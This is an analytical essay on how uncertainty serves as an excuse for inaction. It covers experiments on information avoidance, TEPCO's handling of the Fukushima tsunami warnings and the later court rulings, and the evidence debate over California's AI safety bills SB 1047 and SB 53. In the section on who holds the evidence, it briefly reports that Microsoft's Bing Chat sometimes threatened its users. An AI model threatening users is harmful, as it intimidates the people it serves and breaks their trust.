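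The experiment only partly reproduced Exley's result. Risk to the charity's money lowered participants' valuations by 1 to 3 points more when the alternative was their own cash, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was 7 to 9 points when Garcia and colleagues included the 71 people who had refused every donation. But those people's results are difficult to interpret. The researchers assumed they valued a €30 donation at €10 when they really valued it at less, so plain selfishness could look like an excuse.

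If Garcia and colleagues are right, a speaker gains little by showing that a danger is uncertain in Knight's sense rather than merely a risk, because people who want a reason not to pay can use either. Haisley and Weber's experiment suggests otherwise, and nobody has settled which is correct.

### When uncertainty makes people more careful

Uncertainty does not always make people more selfish. *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior* (Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between not knowing whether an act will cause a bad outcome and not knowing how badly that outcome would hurt someone. A person with flu who goes to work may not know whether a colleague will catch it, or whether the colleague would then spend a few days in bed or become seriously ill.

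In their first study, about 830 people recruited online played either an open version of the money game or a version with a button like the one Dana and colleagues had used. The researchers also varied what participants knew about the recipient. Some learned that the recipient was poor and depended on such payments for food and shelter, and some learned that the recipient was well off. Others learned only that the recipient might be poor, rich or somewhere in between. A final group learned nothing about the recipient's income.

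As in earlier experiments, participants were less generous when they could remain unsure what effect their choice would have. But those who did not know whether the recipient was poor were more generous than those who heard nothing about income, and much more generous than those who knew the recipient was rich. They behaved statistically indistinguishably from people who knew the recipient was poor, even though they could have told themselves that the recipient probably did not need the money.

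A second study ruled out that participants had assumed most online workers are poor. Kappes and colleagues told participants that they would be paired at random with one of three people, who had low, middle and high incomes, and the result was the same. In a third study, people expected others to condemn selfishness when it was uncertain how severe the harm would be, but to accept it when it was uncertain whether any harm would follow.

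The effect was modest, though it was stronger when the researchers made the uncertainty about the harm more noticeable. Simply mentioning poverty did not explain it, because in a fourth study participants who heard that their own recipient might be poor were more generous than those who heard only that some people taking part were. The contrast between the two kinds of uncertainty suggests that a party that wants to carry on as before benefits more from doubt about whether harm is occurring than from doubt about how much it affects the people harmed. Cigarette makers disputed whether smoking caused lung cancer, and they would have gained much less by arguing that nobody knew how much a given patient would suffer from it. Lee Raymond's claim that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had warmed the planet was also about whether the harm was happening.

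### From students to companies and governments

The experiments show that people who are generous when they can see the consequences may behave selfishly when they can avoid seeing them. A firm can therefore remain ignorant even if nobody in it has bad character. The experiments also show that having a stake in the outcome can change how people weigh a risk even when they all have the same facts. This effect is difficult to establish from company files.

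These experiments can't show that any particular company used uncertainty as an excuse. In the button game, looking was free and instant, and the experimenter knew what it would reveal. A company may need years and millions of dollars to find out whether a product is harmful, so it can have innocent reasons for not running a study. And if a change of screen layout can substantially alter the rate of ignorance, the 40% average from the meta-analysis is weak evidence of how many boards of directors would decline to commission a test.

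Larger stakes could make companies either more or less likely than the students to avoid information. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information more often when it costs more to obtain or when fairness would be more expensive, and both are usually true of companies. Companies may also escape some blame by not looking, since experimenters have found that people punish a selfish choice less if the person who made it had deliberately avoided learning its effects. But companies also employ safety staff to look for risks, and regulators and courts can demand to know why a company did not look, whereas the students chose anonymously and answered to nobody.

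Officials who decide for the public are in some ways closer to the participants who divided money between two charities. Those participants could not keep any of the money, and a fifth of them still left the information hidden. Similarly, an official with no money to gain may not ask for an estimate of a danger because they want to avoid a painful choice between two groups of citizens.

Most of these experiments also test individuals deciding alone, while decisions in organisations involve colleagues and advisers. Spiekermann, in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, argues that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. That could have helped the mortgage managers keep believing in the housing market. Advisers may not correct such beliefs if their clients can choose whom to hire. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which advisers who knew how a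 choice would affect others competed for clients. Clients who preferred not to know sought out advisers who would withhold the information, and having informed advisers available made little difference to how generous people were.

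## Fukushima and the tsunami called unforeseeable

In 2008, civil engineers at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, told managers that a tsunami could flood the plant. The managers put off doing anything about it. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022), the water stood up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings and disabled the emergency power systems inside. Without power, workers could not cool three of the reactors. The fuel overheated, hydrogen exploded, and a large amount of radioactive material escaped.

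In its June 2012 accident report, TEPCO wrote that its employees had "never imagined" such an earthquake and tsunami and "could not possibly have imagined it" (Okuyama, 2026, *TEPCO and its governance*). The company was claiming both that it did not know and that it could not have known.

### Soteigai

After the accident, Japanese news media often used the word *soteigai*, which means "beyond what was assumed". The psychologist Tomio Kinoshita explained its engineering sense in Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Assumptions & the Unforeseen* (2012). *Sotei* are the target values that engineers choose when designing under uncertainty, such as the height of wave a plant must withstand. Competent designers know that a higher wave may come, but any accident that exceeds the chosen values is still *soteigai*, whether or not the designers had good reasons for choosing them.

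Kinoshita listed five reasons why a danger might fall outside the assumptions. It may be extremely unlikely, like a meteorite hitting a reactor. Most experts may have thought it unlikely while a minority disagreed. The designers may have left it out to save money, because they were overconfident, or because nobody noticed it. Ignorance explains only the last case, but people use the same word for all five.

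Kinoshita thought only a minority of experts had believed a tsunami that large was possible. He blamed the loss of power on overconfidence, because government safety guidelines had exempted operators from planning for a long blackout.

### What was on record by 2002

Large tsunamis had struck Japan's north-eastern coast in 869, 1611 and 1896, and another struck further south in 1677. When TEPCO received permission to build the plant, it planned for a wave of about 3.1 metres. By 2008 it had raised the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level.

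In July 2002 the government's Earthquake Research Committee published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, where one plate of the earth's crust slides under another. The committee concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. It estimated the chance of such an earthquake somewhere in the zone at about 20% within 30 years and 30% within 50 years.

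Simple counting gives nearly the same figures. The committee knew of three such earthquakes in about 400 years, or one every 133 years on average. If they occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−t/133), which is 20% for 30 years and 31% for 50.

The calculation works only if the whole trench counts as one zone, because none of the three earthquakes had happened off Fukushima. In February 2002 a panel of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose members included power company researchers, had published a method that split the sea into smaller areas. The method assumed that the trench off Fukushima had no source of large tsunamis. As Knight's account would suggest, the odds depended on how broadly experts defined a similar case, which determined whether they counted three earthquakes or none.

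### An estimate of 15.7 metres

In 2006 Japan's nuclear regulator told operators to check their plants against extremely rare tsunamis that could still occur during a plant's lifetime. TEPCO's civil engineers decided to use the 2002 assessment. Using that assessment, a TEPCO subsidiary reported in spring 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the south-eastern edge of the site and flood the ground near reactor 4 to a depth of about 2.6 metres.

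The engineers began studying seawalls and breakwaters. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 assessment, and to keep the existing design height until the society finished. One of the engineers, Makoto Takao, later testified that he "lost heart". His superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". Another manager told prosecutors that there had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

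In 2009 Sakai's group proposed a team from several departments to work on tsunami protection. A manager in another group objected that he could hardly ask busy manufacturers to work on the problem when the wave height wasn't settled. It wasn't settled because Muto had asked for more research, and his request had become a reason not to do any other work on the problem.

Asking for a second opinion on a disputed forecast is not wilful ignorance, and waiting for one can be sensible if little can go wrong in the meantime. But TEPCO could have reduced the danger cheaply while it waited. Okuyama found that Japan Atomic Power, another operator, waterproofed its Tokai Daini plant between December 2008 and September 2009 for 33 million yen (a few hundred thousand dollars). TEPCO's own staff had listed waterproofing as an option in February 2008. TEPCO also withheld the 15.7-metre estimate from the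 regulator for nearly three years.

Okuyama mostly blames poor communication, and what happened sounds more like confusion than deceit. The reactor specialists who ran the department knew little about tsunamis, and its head, Masao Yoshida, later called himself "almost an amateur" on the subject.

TEPCO's conduct just before the disaster is harder to explain that way. In February 2011 Takao warned Muto that the regulator might issue instructions, depending on what the government wrote in a new edition of the earthquake assessment. On 3 March TEPCO and other power companies met the officials preparing it. TEPCO asked them to change wording that readers could take to mean that earthquakes like the one in 869 had happened repeatedly. Five days later, a revised draft included a sentence about insufficient data. TEPCO says it only wanted the text to reflect the state of knowledge, and the data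 may have been thin. But it asked privately for more emphasis on uncertainty when it had reason to expect that a clearer warning would bring regulation.

### Estimating a failure from its parts

Paté-Cornell (2012) argues in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* that people in industry and government have used both phrases as excuses to wait for an accident before managing a risk. "Black swan" refers to uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and "perfect storm" to uncertainty from chance.

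According to Stanford University's summary of the research, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), Paté-Cornell considers true black swans extremely rare and cites the AIDS virus as one of the few examples. Most new dangers give some warning. A perfect storm is a rare combination of events that people have already observed separately, so an analyst can estimate how often they will coincide.

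Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. Engineers instead divide a plant into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and work out which combinations would cause an accident. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all power in a given year is:

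0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or once in 100,000 years

Suppose both generators are in a basement, and a flood that would cut all power comes once in 10,000 years. The flood is ten times as likely to black out the plant as all the other failures combined. Paté-Cornell therefore insists that analysts include outside events and the ways one failure makes another more likely.

TEPCO already had most of the numbers it needed for such a calculation, as Okuyama shows:

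| Event at Fukushima Daiichi | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|
| Tsunami above the design height (2008) | about once in 1,000 years |
| Tsunami above the 10-metre site (by the end of 2010) | slightly less than once in 10,000 years |
| Failure of a reactor's containment, as published in 2002 and 2004 | 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years |

The published figures for containment failure left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Some of TEPCO's engineers knew that a wave that flooded the site would almost certainly disable the power supply, so a meltdown was at least as likely as such a wave. Over 40 years of operation, the chance was nearly 0.4%. Okuyama argues that watertight doors and spare power supplies could have reduced the chance that a flood would damage the reactor core to one in ten or less. Tsunamis would then have been expected to damage the core about once in 100,000 years, which is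 roughly the regulator's goal for containment failure.

The weak point of this method is the estimate of how often such a tsunami occurs, which experts disputed. TEPCO got its figures by averaging the opinions of seismologists, tsunami researchers and its own engineers. When the regulator asked about the new earthquake assessment in August 2002, TEPCO put off action by replying that it would deal with the matter using probabilities. After the accident, it excused its inaction by saying that methods for assessing tsunami risk in this way had still been under development.

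### Hindsight bias and the charge that they should have known

In July 2012 a commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the accident was a man-made disaster that TEPCO and the regulators could have foreseen and prevented. TEPCO, by then largely owned by the government, conceded in March 2013 that waterproofing or backup power might have prevented the worst. Some departments had opposed any such admission because former managers might face lawsuits. The admission could hurt TEPCO in court, but Takafumi Anegawa, the engineer behind it, thought the company could never run reactors again if it showed no more remorse than it had in 2012.

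The best reason to distrust these conclusions is hindsight bias, since everyone who reached them knew that the tsunami had come. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas on the border of Bengal, each with four possible outcomes. Some participants did not learn the outcome, while others were told, not always truthfully, that a particular one had occurred. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

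People who did not know the ending gave an outcome 25% on average, because the four probabilities had to add up to 100%. People who were told that an outcome had occurred gave it about 11 points more, or roughly 36%, according to MediaCat's *I knew it all along*. In further experiments, people overestimated both what they would have known without being told the ending and what others had known.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments, with 890 participants, and two failures. If the effect is as large as Fischhoff found, it could tip a close judgement, such as whether a disputed forecast gave TEPCO enough reason to build a seawall.

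Critics can guard against the bias by relying on what people wrote or did before the event, such as the 15.7-metre estimate, TEPCO's probabilities and the waterproofing at Tokai Daini. The engineers' testimony came after the disaster, so it is more open to the bias. One of them, Toshimichi Kaneto, told a court that in 2008 he had been "pretty sure" the new study would confirm the danger, but he may have remembered being more certain than he was. Old documents do not remove the bias entirely, because investigators search for the ones that match what happened. To judge how alarming the 2008 estimate should have looked, they would also need to know how many similar estimates existed for plants that no tsunami ever hit.

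### Six rulings on much the same record

| Date | Court and case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial | Three former executives acquitted |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court, residents against the state | State not liable |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders against executives | Four former executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals upheld |
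| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals of the two surviving executives upheld |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' case | Award reversed |

TEPCO could not avoid paying residents by calling the tsunami unforeseeable, because Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable. Foreseeability did matter to the executives' own liability, as it may in negligence claims against AI developers.

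Public prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel twice voted to prosecute, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* by CNIC, a group that opposes nuclear power. Muto and two other executives stood trial over the deaths of 44 patients during a hospital evacuation, among other charges. The trial court doubted that the 2002 assessment was "objectively reliable". Risk Frontiers reports that it also held that the executives could not realistically have predicted every possible tsunami. That sets the standard very high, since they needed to foresee only a flood above 10 metres. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed that the assessment would not have led people to recognise "the realistic possibility of a giant tsunami", as translated in Hamabe's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*.

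The shareholders won at first, perhaps because civil courts demand weaker proof than criminal ones. They had sued on TEPCO's behalf, and the court ordered four former executives to pay the company the equivalent of $97 billion. Fortune (2022) called this the first verdict against TEPCO executives. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it. They added that nuclear operators must prevent even unlikely accidents.

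The High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the presiding judge, Toshikazu Kino, thought TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment did not give the company enough reason to start building defences quickly. Both civil courts took the assessment seriously, but they disagreed about how certain a warning must be before a company has to spend money on it.

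The most detailed defence of the assessment comes from Mamoru Miura, the one dissenter among four Supreme Court justices in the 2022 case against the state. He had to address three points against the assessment. In 2003 the Earthquake Research Committee itself had graded its confidence in the location and probability of such earthquakes as C, or "slightly low". In 2006 a government disaster council had excluded earthquakes off Fukushima from its planning. Some researchers also thought that these earthquakes needed seabed features missing from the southern part of the trench.

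Miura answered that the low grade was due to a lack of data, that the council had been making policy rather than judging the science, and that a 1992 earthquake in Nicaragua had happened without those features. More importantly, the law required operators to guard against even extremely rare disasters. He concluded that uncertainty about the size of a tsunami meant operators needed a larger safety margin, whereas the High Court later treated uncertainty as a reason the executives could wait.

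In 2022, the Supreme Court majority called the 15.7-metre estimate reasonable and decided the case on causation, although some news reports, including Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023), state that the court found the disaster unforeseeable. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would have built a seawall designed for the estimated wave, mainly on the south-eastern side. They concluded that this wall would probably not have prevented the accident, because the real earthquake released more than 20 times as much energy as the one in the 2002 assessment, and water also poured in from the east.

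This reasoning assumes that TEPCO would have built only a wall. The majority found that before 2011 experts did not generally consider a wall insufficient. Miura replied that TEPCO would have needed to waterproof its emergency power during the years it takes to build a wall, and that the technology to do so existed. The work at Tokai Daini supports his point about the technology, but one operator's precaution does not show that others would have taken it. Even Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who sided with the majority, felt that TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow".

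The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case was pending in July 2025. Their lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, argues that under the High Court's reasoning nobody could ever be liable, because earthquakes and tsunamis are still impossible to predict (IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). This overstates the ruling, since the High Court also suggested that directors today might be liable if a similar accident happened again. Still, directors have little legal reason to prevent a first disaster if they can be held liable only for a second.

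## California's AI safety bill and the demand for evidence first

In 2024, California's legislators passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) to prevent disasters that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems might cause or help people to cause. They had nothing as exact as the wave height, flood depth and rough frequency that TEPCO's engineers had given their managers. Opponents argued that the state should wait for better evidence, and the governor vetoed the bill. Some researchers then compared the demand for evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies.

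### What SB 1047 would have required

Developers train an AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, by having computers adjust billions of numbers until the model fits a vast amount of data. According to AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It addressed "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered similar destruction by a model acting with little human supervision, and other harms as grave as these.

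Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with the secrets blacked out. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was "unreasonable". Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fortune (2024) adds that the bill would have protected employees who raised safety concerns and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply.

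Tests, audits, incident reports and whistleblowers all produce evidence. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would have restricted developers even if it produced no evidence. A legislator could therefore have thought the evidence too thin to justify the ban and still have wanted the tests.

### "Little scientific evidence"

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of other harms such as discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren had no product to sell, but she represented part of Silicon Valley and described high technology as the engine of California's prosperity.

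A week later, she and seven other House members from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology wrote that their arguments appeared to echo those of big companies that make open-source models, which others can download and adapt.

Lofgren wrote about evidence of harm. Wiener replied that there was substantial evidence of risk, and that the federal standards agency had named AI's possible role in such weapons as an area of concern. Both could be right, since neither claimed that a model had already killed large numbers of people. But evidence of harm comes too late to prevent the first catastrophe, whereas developers can test what a model can do before they release it.

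In his message vetoing the bill on 29 September, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He never called the danger unknowable. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. That is a reason to change the law's scope, and he offered no more evidence that small models were dangerous than Wiener had offered for large ones. Newsom's interest was the state's economy, and early in his message he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

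Business groups had a more direct stake. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models pose "no existential threat to humanity". NetChoice was claiming to know that the danger was absent rather than that it was uncertain. But the research concerned whether models can acquire skills by themselves, and the first harm on the bill's list was the creation or use of a weapon, which a person could attempt with a model's help. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) made a complaint about liability that did not depend on how much anyone knows about AI. It objected to "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability", although the bill repeatedly set the standard at "reasonable care".

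The most general argument for waiting came from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, wrote that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older technology, such as a search engine. He acknowledged his interest that month, saying "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", according to Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*.

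SB 1047 already contained a test of marginal risk, because its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Casado did not say what finding would count as understanding the risk, or who should produce it. He also concluded that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", which does not follow if researchers have yet to establish the marginal risk. His examples of false alarms were fair. People had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for years and, in his view, had minimal effect on security threats.

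Supporters of the bill had interests too. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The reputations of researchers who have warned publicly of AI disasters depend partly on those warnings. Elon Musk's support for the bill is harder to explain by self-interest, because he owned an AI company that might have had to comply. But a newcomer can benefit from rules that bind larger rivals.

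### Tobacco in 1965 and climate in 1990

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) present three passages with the subjects blacked out and ask readers which one is about AI. The passages are hard to tell apart. In the first, from 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In the second, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from the House members' letter about SB 1047.

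The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared motive, because people who are sincerely unsure and people who are stalling would both say such things. The available evidence also differed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. Lofgren was writing about AI when researchers had only begun to test whether it could help people make weapons.

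Casper and colleagues also chose two cases in which the people who asked for more evidence were wrong. They would have to count the times when regulators waited and the danger proved imaginary, too, to find out how often such requests are a delaying tactic. They warn readers against judging their opponents by quotations out of context, but they quote Newsom's call for evidence without his sentence about not waiting for a catastrophe. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes much the same case against waiting but concedes that the tobacco analogy has limits, because some leading figures in AI highlight the risks of what their companies are building.

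### Who holds the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that developers control much of the evidence lawmakers say they are waiting for. This is a better argument, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. Until about 2020, developers commonly released the code and methods behind their best systems, but they have since become more selective.

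Companies also have a legal reason not to put possible problems in writing. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect may implicate the company in court. If a legislature won't require disclosure until it has evidence, and companies won't produce evidence until they have to disclose it, the legislature may wait indefinitely without anyone lying. TEPCO's managers created a similar loop when their request for more research became a reason not to work on tsunami defences.

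A good record is also poor evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

Casper and colleagues therefore separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose 15 goals:

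- a government institute to study AI risks
- registration of the most advanced models
- documents describing each model's intended behaviour, the computing power behind it, its security and any procedures for shutting it down
- risk assessments by the developer and by an independent party, a plan for reducing the risks, and reports on what happens after release
- access to these documents for officials, and for the public with sensitive parts removed
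- a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors
- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents.

By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, the institute.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring a company to register a model "practically negligible", since the worst outcome is unnecessary paperwork. This is plausible for registration but less so for all 15 goals together. Independent assessments cost money, and comparing documents in court could expose a developer to damages. They reply that major developers have already promised to do the most burdensome of these. They also accept that the information might lead to stricter laws, but only if it persuades legislators that such laws are necessary.

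### The case for a high standard

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), the statement that Casper and colleagues criticise most. They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They thought major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

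Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had business interests that the statement did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. The statement listed only universities and research institutes. In October 2024 its website added a note that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them.

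The researchers should have disclosed these ties, because a legislator reading the statement might not have known about them. But Casper and colleagues overstate this when they call the ties "conveniently hidden". Some were public, and in December 2024 Brice described one of the five, Fei-Fei Li, as the founder of World Labs. Casper and colleagues made no such allegation about the other twelve signatories.

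Bommasani and colleagues also asked for much of what their critics want. They wanted more transparency from developers, suggested a registry of capable models, and called for an early-warning system "as soon as possible" because much riskier models were likely to appear soon. They proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance how to respond to possible findings, so that people who disagreed about the future could still agree on what to do if a given danger appeared. Tobacco companies, by contrast, never said what evidence would change their minds. Casper and colleagues' strongest criticism of the statement is that its milestones were too vague to tell when researchers had met them.

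In July 2025 all seventeen, with three others, made more specific proposals, including incentives to test models before release and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in them. They acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had exploited uncertainty to avoid regulation. This time they listed their outside interests, and at least eight of the twenty had ties to companies.

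A mistaken law can do harm. House Science Committee Democrats published Lofgren's warning that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for what strangers did with them, which would hurt the small companies that build on those models. She also thought few entrepreneurs would build a product on a system that its maker could switch off. Newsom feared that a law covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. Casado said that some technology rules backfire, such as compulsory "back doors" in encryption, which can weaken security. Lawmakers should consider these harms even when the people pointing them out stand to gain.

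### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim when the evidence is incomplete. How much evidence people should require depends on how much harm each error would do. For example, a faint smell of smoke is enough reason to check the kitchen but not to flood the house.

A simple rule makes this precise. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Acting costs C, and not acting costs pL on average. Acting is therefore better when pL is greater than C, or:

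p > C / L

If the precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 1/50, or 2%. Someone who insists on being 95% sure before acting is treating a needless precaution as 19 times as bad as an avoidable disaster, although in this example the disaster is 50 times as bad as the precaution.

The threshold rises if the precaution is expensive or often fails. If it would prevent only a fraction e of the expected loss, the rule becomes p > C / (eL). With a loss of 50 units, four invented examples give:

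| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and fully effective | 1 | 100% | 2% |
| Cheap but unreliable | 1 | 25% | 8% |
| Costly ban | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| Reporting duty | 0.05 | 10% | 1% |

No single standard of evidence therefore suits a whole bill. The same evidence could be too weak to justify banning the release of models but more than enough to justify requiring incident reports. This supports Casper and colleagues' distinction between kinds of regulation and is consistent with Bommasani and colleagues, who asked for a high standard only for highly committal policy.

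The rule also shows how interests can affect a demand for evidence without any dishonesty. A company that pays the whole cost of the precaution (1 unit) but would bear only a tenth of the loss (5 units) has a threshold of 20%, ten times the public's. If everyone agrees that the probability is 10%, the company will sincerely find the case for action too weak. A campaigner who pays none of the cost will want the precaution at any probability above zero.

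Advocates of precaution can abuse the rule by imagining a bigger disaster. If the loss is 50 million units, a probability of one in 50 million is enough to justify a cost of 1 unit. Advocates should therefore give evidence that the loss would be as large as they claim and that their measure would prevent it. Applying the rule also requires a probability, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone can meaningfully estimate one for the gravest AI risks. But a legislator only needs good reason to think that the probability is above or below the threshold.

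### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom's advisers worked on a report about how California should govern advanced AI. Li, one of its three leaders, had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI*. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They pointed out that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode, and they also counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence. This conclusion carries extra weight because Li had opposed the bill and ran an AI company.

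They also found that the evidence had changed since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These findings concerned what models could do, not actual attacks. Still, anyone who repeated Lofgren's sentence afterward would have had to explain why the findings did not count as evidence.

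The companies had published these results themselves, whereas tobacco companies hid theirs. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues discussed the tobacco and oil industries at length but said they were not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. They drew the narrower lesson that outsiders need a way to check what companies say about their own products.

The report also quotes a passage on the "evidence dilemma" from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If governments act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared. Judgments about inductive risk involve weighing these same two errors against each other. Bommasani and Casper both contributed to the 2025 edition, and the 2026 edition discusses the dilemma again.

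Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mostly on disclosure. The California State Assembly (2025) explained that, under amendments from July 2025, developers would have to reveal whether they could shut down a model in an emergency but, unlike under SB 1047, would not have to keep that ability. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

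A 2025 draft of SB 53, as the California State Assembly summarised it, defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Under a definition like this, a developer can gain by arguing that a danger was unforeseeable, because its duties may then not apply.

Andreessen Horowitz still favours the earlier standard. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, the firm says new federal laws should be "evidence-based, clearly defining marginal risks". It also wants existing criminal and consumer law to apply to people who use AI to do wrong.

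### Studies of the industry's influence

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a 2026 analysis of how AI companies try to shape the law. Researchers examined 100 news stories about four events between 2023 and 2025, including international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve companies instead of the public.

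The main arguments in those stories were that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are "red tape". Both are claims about the burden of regulation, so uncertainty about the danger may be a smaller part of the industry's case than the comparison with tobacco implies. But the researchers relied on what journalists chose to report. They were also looking for corporate influence, so their count cannot show whether campaigners for regulation use similar methods.

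For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of equal length. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles.

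Tran and colleagues found little sign that businesses use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. But they do see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delaying tactic, and how little evidence businesses cite.

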